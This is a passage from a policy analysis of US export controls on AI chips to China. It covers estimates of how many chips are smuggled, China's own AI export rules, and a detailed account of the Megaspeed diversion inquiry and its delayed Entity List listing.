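The timing of the announcement also mattered, because it came days after the scandal over Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive, and just as President Trump was leaving to meet President Xi. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading company eToro, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the rule could be a "fresh bargaining chip". If the US government trades the rule away, that will not mean diversion has fallen.

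The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions or a lower status in the US licensing system. Such threats could persuade a reluctant ministry to act, but also to publicise fewer cases, since a prosecution is evidence that diversion happened. When Singapore went on the list, it had been prosecuting the Aperia group for 21 months. BIS would encourage honest reporting by visibly rewarding such cases, for instance with faster licence approvals.

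Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need a licence under the five-country rule. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, and the type, quantity and shipping date of the chips. The exception makes some sense because American courts can reach an American parent company more easily than an independent foreign operator.

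The location of a company's headquarters is a weak sign of its honesty. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American companies. A similar front company could order servers for a "Malaysian office" without a licence, and BIS would learn its name only after the servers had left. BIS can limit the damage by checking each new name in the reports straight away and visiting the sites of the first few deliveries.

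The exception also favours American cloud companies over their local competitors. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that ABES, a Brazilian software industry association, says the exception could create unequal competition. Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the effect. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that officials had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but that it had caused little alarm in the government.

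Most Southeast Asian governments whose responses are on record chose to cooperate. Singapore's digital development minister met the head of BIS and asked for "trusted access" for legitimate companies. Johari told Malaysian operators to follow the American rules if they wanted American chips. Kirida said Thailand would talk to the US government to make sure chip supplies continued.

BIS could help Malaysia in return. It will now receive either a licence application or a monthly report for almost every new sale of advanced chips there. These filings contain much of the list Johari requested. American law generally keeps them confidential, but officials can release them when they decide this serves the national interest. If Malaysia received the names and still did nothing, BIS would have much better grounds for calling it unwilling.

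### China's objections and its own controls

The Chinese government rejects the American controls altogether. The foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry warned the measure could undermine trade rules and disrupt chip supplies, and indicated China might retaliate. Since buying restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, officials there have no reason to help BIS trace smuggled servers.

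China objects to laws that reach across borders, but it has also announced such rules itself. In October 2025 it announced rules, similar to the American foreign direct product rule, requiring a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them within weeks.

Chinese officials also discourage companies from buying American chips, for reasons of security and industrial policy. In September 2025 regulators were pushing back against Nvidia purchases but had not ordered companies to stop, according to Asia Financial. Later that year the government reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Because of this pressure, licensing figures are a poor guide to what China receives. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese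 companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

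Chinese enforcers would face many of the problems that BIS has, and some worse ones. Suppose a Hangzhou company trains a restricted model and its Singapore subsidiary wants to run it in Johor. An employee can copy the weights over an encrypted connection in an afternoon, leaving customs no shipment to inspect. The company might also claim that the model in Johor is an exempt open-source version with small changes. To test that claim, investigators would have to compare the two sets of weights, which means getting access to the server in Malaysia.

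Malaysian officials might decline to enforce a foreign rule, as Singapore does with American ones. A single data-centre operator could hold the evidence for both an American inquiry into its chips and a Chinese inquiry into its customer's model. Both governments would want the customer's ownership papers and access logs, and the operator might not be able to satisfy one without angering the other.

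### Lessons from multilateral monitoring

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is the main international agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, agree on lists of goods to control and exchange information about sales and refused licences. Each member decides on its own licences and enforces its own controls. Wassenaar has no inspectors and cannot penalise a member that ignores its commitments.

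China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though Singapore and Taiwan use similar control lists. The group's decisions need consensus, which has been difficult to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several members have since adopted chip controls through national laws instead. A common list would still help an assessor, because a country that has accepted it can't easily dismiss a breach as a violation of another country's rules.

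The United Nations Security Council made its sanctions on North Korea binding on every member state, and from 2009 a panel of up to eight experts investigated breaches. The experts wrote to governments and companies, analysed ship movements and bank records, visited some sites and published regular reports. They could not compel answers, but a government that ignored them risked being named in a report. All five permanent members of the council had nationals on the panel, which gave its findings unusual authority but also exposed it to political pressure. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of getting the experts to alter a report.

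In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and its mandate ended on 30 April. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel was no longer there to monitor compliance. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. Russia can't veto the team, but the team has no UN mandate and consists entirely of governments that support the sanctions, so other governments can dismiss its findings as partisan more easily than they could the panel's.

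A UN panel on AI chips is not possible while China has a veto, and there are no UN sanctions for it to monitor. A group of willing governments could still pool customs data and publish cases. The North Korea panel's practice of sending allegations to the accused government and printing its reply would be worth copying. In Malaysia's case, for example, readers could compare the American account of the 27 servers with whatever Malaysian customs found in its files.

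## Estimating how much gets through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Malaysian and American records might show what happened to 27 servers, but neither government knows how many others took the same route. Sellers often don't know where their chips end up, according to CNAS. In 2025, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and they need Beijing's permission to visit buyers in China. Outside researchers traced American chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers captured the weapons, but nobody in China has a similar reason to help researchers.

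### Diverted chips and resold chips

Analysts can estimate chip smuggling from how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains or from how many reach buyers in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both methods.

For the first method, Epoch listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so two disputed cases make up almost 90% of the total.

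The researchers then corrected for false and overstated allegations. They counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the unresolved Megaspeed count. They assumed that about 80% of the remaining reporting was accurate, and that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion. The midpoints of these ranges give about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which falls to 150,000 after the discount for inaccurate reports and rises to 610,000 after the allowance for undetected cases. The researchers also ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain number at random from its range, and the median result was 530,000.

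The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and some talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. If 75 sellers sold 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so this leaves out part of the trade. If dealers handle 82% of it, which is Epoch's median estimate, the total rises to about 146,000.

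Large dealers can change this result a lot. Five sellers at the top of the range would add 60,000 chips. The Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, after the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the truth lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power.

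The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either method (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale). Averaging two estimates narrows the range, but this is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors. Five reported deals appear in both lists, and the dealers in the Financial Times's report may have been selling some of the Super Micro servers. The true total may therefore be more likely to fall below 290,000 than the stated odds imply.

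### What the detection rate does to the total

The assumed share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found drives the first method:

total = known chips ÷ share detected

Suppose they know of 100,000 smuggled chips.

| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 125,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |
| 25% | 400,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 |

The 100,000 known chips are not enough to determine which row is right. Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note, with a middle value of about 25% in both. It drew on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That is reasonable, and it fits the Super Micro case. But tax authorities can estimate what they miss by auditing some taxpayers at random, whereas nobody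 inspects a random sample of Chinese data centres.

An independent sample of smuggled chips would help researchers estimate the detection rate. If they obtained the serial numbers of 1,000 restricted chips running in China and found that 200 came from known cases, the rate would be roughly 20%. Lava, an Israeli security firm, has shown one way to find such chips. It found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom through monitoring software that anyone could reach from outside, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is too few for this test, and Lava could not establish where the chips physically were.

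Assuming a fixed detection rate also means that each enforcement success raises the estimate of total smuggling. If prosecutors uncover another 50,000 chips, the 100,000 known chips become 150,000, and at 25% the estimated total rises from 400,000 to 600,000. But the total might still be 400,000, in which case investigators have found 37.5% of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a similar increase in its own model. News of the Super Micro case raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, though no additional chips had entered China.

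### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Middle | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | Smuggled chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | Smuggled H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Smuggled H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Grunewald | November 2026 | Smuggled and rented chips as a share of China's computing power | Almost half | – |

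The CNAS and Epoch estimates for 2024 are close when both are counted in chips, at 140,000 and 169,000. In H100-equivalents they are further apart, at 103,000 and 159,000, because CNAS assumed that more of the chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk added the 140,000 to its own 2025 figure as if every chip were an H100, which makes its total nearly 40,000 too high based on CNAS's assumed mix of chips. By 2025, chip counts understated computing power because smugglers were moving B200s, each equivalent to more than two H100s.

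The percentages are shares of different totals. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, and 6% of its capacity for inference (running finished models). Epoch's "third" is a share of all the chips China had accumulated by the end of 2025, excluding those it rented abroad. If ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents is added to that total, the share represented by Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents falls from about 35% to 23%.

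Grunewald's "almost half" counts rented chips in both the numerator and the denominator. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from foreign companies, 904,000 made at home, 452,000 smuggled and 1,026,000 rented. The smuggled and rented chips make up a similar share, 52% of the total. But most of them are rented, and much of the renting was probably legal, so "almost half" is not an estimate of smuggling.

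The similar results are only weak confirmation because the estimates draw on one another. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS paper, ChinaTalk built on that paper's 2024 figure, and Epoch took its 2024 seller numbers from the same model.

Past forecasts are another reason to be cautious about these estimates. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, October 2023) estimated that a determined effort could bring in about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with a 95% chance of between 150 and 200,000. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000. Either smuggling grew beyond the range the forecasters thought likely, or the later estimates are too high.

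The allegations also keep growing. According to Grunewald, The Information reported in November 2026 that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, citing two people who know her. That is more than the total on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. It is unclear how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's purchases, and the company denies smuggling.

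### Testing the totals against other evidence

Trade statistics provide the most independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 91,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order, or 57,000 B200s (about 130,000 H100-equivalents) at the $450,000 assumed earlier for a B200 server. This route alone could therefore account for 14% to 20% of Epoch's median estimate.

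The gap may also have innocent causes, such as resale through Hong Kong. The figures fit large-scale smuggling and make the lowest estimates less likely, but they can't confirm 660,000.

China's official total gives another check. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so the official figure would equal about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch estimates that China made or legally bought the equivalent of about 1.2 million, and ChinaTalk estimates 1.36 million. Subtracting these leaves the equivalent of 240,000 to 400,000 H100s.

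This remainder is well below Epoch's median, though its upper part is within Epoch's range. It is also uncertain, because a 10% error in the official figure would change it by 160,000 and companies may not have declared every chip. If the figure in the speech was for 8-bit operations, the total would be only 800,000, which is less than China's legal and domestically made supply, so the official figure would have to be incomplete.

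Workloads give weaker evidence of how many chips get through. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates how many chips China would need to train its models and run its chatbots, recommendation systems and surveillance. The minimum is 558,000 H100-equivalents, which China's legal and domestic supply could cover on paper. The analysis reaches 2.8 million, almost exactly the total from ChinaTalk's count of chips, by assuming that only 20% of the chips are in use at any moment. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, so the match does little to confirm the count.

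The models contain some evidence about the chips that trained them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of leading Chinese models and found signs that Moonshot's K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data centre abroad. This evidence supports the claim that Chinese developers had access to restricted chips, but it doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

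National electricity figures can't settle the total. The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would need roughly 0.8 to 1.1 gigawatts with cooling, too little to notice in a country with more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. Plans for particular sites are more useful. Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China. That is too many to dismiss as a few dealers' stock, but the plans don't show that the chips were delivered.

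The highest recent estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China and that the Commerce Department had come to a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides the figure by each chip's rated power and gets 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of the servers and cooling, the total is about 900,000 H200s or 650,000 B200s. In H100-equivalents, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.9 million to 3.4 million, and only the lower values are compatible with Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis's figure may also cover much of 2026.

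Chinese companies' complaints of chip shortages are consistent with almost any estimate of how many chips get through. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. A company that could use 100,000 chips will complain of a shortage whether it has 10,000 or 50,000, and complaining publicly may also help persuade Washington to relax the rules.

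### Official admissions and Nvidia's denials

Officials now openly acknowledge that smuggling happens. BIS did so in February 2026, and on 22 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News, "Yes, there are chips that have ended up in places that they should not." He cited a case that his former office had brought against three people accused of diverting chips to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*. He gave no number, so his remark adds little to the evidence about the scale of smuggling.

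Nvidia took longer to acknowledge diversion. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of it, although Singapore had already begun prosecuting Aperia's managers. On 1 December 2026 he told a House committee under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. Two days later he acknowledged smuggling to the Senate.

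Nvidia still disputes the scale. In October 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of "less than one half of one percent", a "drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. The percentage may be accurate. Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000. But court cases cover only the diversion that investigators detected. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but a third of China's. ChinaTalk's median for smuggled computing power is half its figure for Chinese-made chips, which contradicts the "drop in the bucket" comparison.

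### Whether the controls work

Judging whether export controls work requires estimating both how many chips are smuggled into China and how many Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought 5 million H100-equivalents and 660,000 were smuggled, the controls stopped most of the trade. If they would have bought 1 million, the same amount of smuggling would mean the controls stopped about a third.

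Prices give some idea of how much trouble smugglers have. According to CNAS, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by mid-2026 black-market prices had doubled within a few months. Tighter enforcement could cause such a rise, but so could higher demand everywhere.

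Analysts should therefore compare a server's price in China with its legal price at the same time. If a server costs $300,000 in America and $600,000 in China, the premium is 100%. If the prices later reach $450,000 and $700,000, the Chinese price has risen but the premium has fallen to 56%, which suggests that smuggling has become easier.

Delay matters because a developer that gets its chips a year late may release its model late too. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company used Huawei chips for training. The overall gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret, because better algorithms and imitation of American models can narrow it even if the chip controls work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, although the United States has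 roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

Smuggled chips can be a small share of American output but a large share of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that if all exports to China stopped in 2026 and nobody smuggled, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. Elsewhere, the institute assumes that smuggling equals 4% of American chip makers' planned output, or 276,000 chips. On a rough calculation, smuggling on that scale would more than double what China obtained and cut the American advantage from 31 times to about 14 times.

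China's own AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it can't make many of them. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory, its total output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, Epoch AI estimates. Smuggled Nvidia chips therefore matter more to a Chinese developer than their number alone would indicate, if it can assemble enough of them in one place. Nvidia won't repair smuggled clusters, and chips scattered among hundreds of small buyers can't train a leading model.

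Even H100-equivalents can undervalue the newest chips. On an Epoch index for running AI agents, one GB300, the B300 sold with Nvidia's own processor, equals eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A consignment of 10,000 GB300s would count as about 34,000 H100-equivalents, yet by the index it could do the work of 80,000 H200s. In a test with Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, however, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that Epoch's calculation predicted.

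## Deciding how to act on a suspicion: the Megaspeed inquiry

An official can't decide what to do about one buyer from an estimate of the national total. Suppose BIS analysts suspect, from some odd orders and a tip, that a cloud company in Singapore is sending servers on to China. They could hold up the next shipment within days, but that evidence wouldn't be enough to convict anyone. American officials were in roughly this position in 2024 with Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre firm that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. They did not formally restrict it until November 2026.

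### Seven possible responses

| Response | What officials must be able to show | Speed | What it can cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Nothing, for records BIS already holds; probable cause for a criminal wiretap | Immediate | Chips keep leaving | BIS agents, or the agency with the source |
| Warn the seller | No set standard | Days | The seller may alert the buyer | BIS |
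| Send a letter requiring a licence | An unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or user | Days | Secrecy; other sellers can still ship | BIS |
| Put the buyer on the Entity List | Reasonable cause, from specific facts, to see a significant risk | Weeks to years | Lawful trade with the buyer; diplomatic goodwill | A committee of departments that Commerce chairs |
| Seize the goods | Probable cause | Hours | The chance to follow the goods to the real buyer | Customs, Homeland Security or BIS agents; a judge if the owner objects |
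| Prosecute | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Months to years | Evidence and sometimes sources, which the defence may see | Justice Department, then a jury |
| Publish | No set standard, but someone must declassify any secrets | Days | Sources; an innocent firm's reputation | Agency heads, or whoever leaks |

The third option, an "is informed" letter, is the quickest way to bind a seller. BIS can give notice by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days, without publishing it. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, so to cut off a buyer of Nvidia chips, BIS would have to write to Super Micro, Dell and the distributors as well as Nvidia.

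A listing applies to every seller at once. Departments on the End-User Review Committee can propose a company, and a majority vote adds it. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so a mistaken listing is hard to undo. The committee has 30 days to vote, but the 30 days start only when its Commerce chair circulates the proposal.

The order of the steps also matters. In the Gatekeeper case, agents let the relabelling go ahead and watched it before seizing the goods. If they had stopped the pallets on the first day, they would have had the chips but much less evidence about who wanted them. Waiting worked because the pallets were in New Jersey. If American agents keep watching after servers reach Kuala Lumpur, they may lose the servers.

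How sure officials need to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that the buyer is diverting chips, blocking an order makes sense when

*p* × (harm from a diverted order) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from blocking an honest one).

If a diverted order does three times as much harm as stopping a legitimate one, the threshold for stopping a sale is 25%. In the earlier screening example, 15% of buyers who failed one check were diverters, as were 77% of those who failed two independent checks. On these invented numbers, one failed check justifies more questions and two justify stopping the sale. Neither comes near the standard for a criminal conviction.

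### From the first alert to the no-sale list

The Commerce and Justice departments published their account of the Megaspeed inquiry on 17 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the statement does not include the date.

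The departments have not described the suspicious activity, but some warning signs have since become public. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China. All this could fit either a front company or a firm that openly rented chips to Alibaba, which Megaspeed did and which most lawyers then thought was legal.

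Nvidia's reason for stopping sales is less clear than the date. According to The Korea Times, Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Two days earlier, in a closed interview with two House committees, he could not recall or did not know why sales had stopped, how many chips Megaspeed had bought or what checks Nvidia had made on it, according to the Republican majority's summary. Gioino (2026) points out in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that the records request reached Nvidia a month before the ban. Both the boxes and the request may have contributed to the decision.

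Nvidia describes its ban as voluntary. A spokesperson said Megaspeed was not on the Entity List at the time and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it. So nothing in that period required a server maker or distributor to treat Megaspeed differently from any other buyer in Singapore or Malaysia. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He has asked whether the ban covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Commerce had not answered as of mid-November, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that was hostile to the department's account.

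Trade records offer some support for McGuire. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites records of at least $4.8 billion in purchases between June 2024 and February 2026, eight months after the ban. The usual figure of $4.6 billion covers 2023 to November 2025. The two periods start at different times, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure purchases after November 2025. Some of the late deliveries may also have been orders that server makers had already filled.

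Singapore's investigators held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they asked American agencies to trace server shipments. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that the investigators got little cooperation. If that is right, the US government fell short of the coordination it now expects from Singapore.

### Nvidia's count of the chips

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000, and the auditors found about 86,000. The other 50,000 were worth about $1.7 billion at the average price Megaspeed paid. Grunewald estimates that fewer H200s, about 40,000, have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025.

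Nvidia later said its staff had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one". The company has not published how many chips it found on the later visits or said how its staff checked them.

Inspectors can find fewer chips than expected for harmless reasons. The 136,000 figure comes from import records, which may count a server twice if one Megaspeed company shipped it to another. A first visit can also miss a warehouse. But if inspectors return later, the company can move the same servers from one warehouse to the next between inspections. Auditors can rule this out only if they match every serial number, and because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers, they would also need to switch on a random sample.

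Two further reports make it harder to take Nvidia's revised figure on trust. Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. An operator that rents space to a middleman might not know whose machines are inside, but Nvidia's records should show which buildings its staff entered. Huang also told the Senate that Nvidia was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, though it had found no proof. If its count were complete, Nvidia would have little left to investigate except chips that Megaspeed had since moved or had bought from others.

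Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysian officials have all inspected it without finding that it moved chips illegally, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, but it did not say how many chips it owns or which models. Malaysia's trade ministry has spent months examining whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, sent hardware abroad. The ministry has not reached a finding, though Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

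Chinese loan filings offer another lead. Reuters found that companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates had financed up to 764 AI servers and modules in China, with a declared value of $270 million. HeadTopics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that much of the equipment was listed at a Shanghai data centre. The filings don't show whether the servers held banned chips or how they entered China, and none of the findings ties them to Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. If a lender recorded serial numbers, investigators could test the connection by having Nvidia compare them with its sales to Megaspeed.

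### Who was allowed to speak to Nvidia

The BIS agents on the case needed Nvidia's help, because only Nvidia and its server partners could identify the machines that had gone to Megaspeed. In 2025 someone at Commerce told the agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called Kessler some weeks earlier. A separate order barred the agents from naming Megaspeed in communications outside the department.

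In August 2025, after the agents had declined a meeting, Teter emailed them to say that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its work, and then took over the case.

A BIS spokesman answered that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents the same thing and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter wanted to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction, on what authority, or whether it slowed the inquiry.

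YAC News rightly cautions that the order of events doesn't show that the call caused the instruction. Large agencies often route contact with an important company through one senior person, and prosecutors often ask civil investigators to stand back so that overlapping interviews don't damage a criminal case. Even so, a seller who is also a witness should not be able to appeal to the superiors of the people asking for its records. The written instruction, with its date and author, would settle much of the question of why it was given. On 1 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025, which would show whether BIS had warned other suppliers.

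### Seventeen months to a listing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*.

The committee's voting rules make this more puzzling. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, the Treasury joins when appropriate, and the Trade Representative has no seat. If the Treasury had taken part, the three departments Bessent named would have been a majority of the five. Either nobody made a formal proposal, or Commerce did not circulate one, or the departments were less united than he suggested. The public record doesn't show which.

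Officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Axios. The sources said Bessent raised Megaspeed with Lutnick at a White House meeting, and that Lutnick resisted a listing because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* reports that Commerce called the account of the meeting false. Fear of Chinese retaliation would be a legitimate reason to hesitate, since Beijing had already restricted rare earths in response to an earlier American measure. But Bessent, who also has to consider trade, still wanted the listing.

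Officials often avoid listing a company under criminal investigation because the listing alerts the company, which may then destroy records. That would have been a weak reason to delay listing Megaspeed, which was alerted in June 2025 when American agents and Singapore police came to its office. It was also fairly easy to argue that Megaspeed posed a "significant risk" after Nvidia's auditors failed to find 50,000 chips later that year, at least until Nvidia revised its count.

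BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit. It covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS based the rule on the risk of diversion and did not state in it that any diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a unit of Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues.

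The listing had a modest direct effect because the five-country rule of 19 November already required a licence to send Megaspeed advanced chips. After the listing, licence applications would probably be refused, and the requirement covered every item under American jurisdiction.

McGuire thinks the listing does almost nothing because it lacks a "Footnote 4" tag, which would extend the controls to more foreign-made goods, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the H100 and its successors, but the rule leaves a gap for weaker chips. Malaysia's instruction to its data centres not to host or serve the listed firms may have a larger effect, because it applies to servers that Megaspeed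 already owns.

Publicity seems to have led Commerce to list Megaspeed when the earlier options had not. The listing came less than four weeks after newspapers began reporting the intelligence about Alice Huang.

### The dispute over Alice Huang

A classified memo that circulated among senior US officials in the spring of 2026 cited intelligence that Alice Huang was a spy for China's Ministry of State Security, according to Barnes, Mickle and colleagues in *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. She had a close personal relationship with Jensen Huang. People briefed on the intelligence said the ministry wanted her to report on him to help it learn about American AI chips, and perhaps to get Nvidia to push for selling its best ones to China. This allegation is separate from the ministry's reported campaign to smuggle chips.

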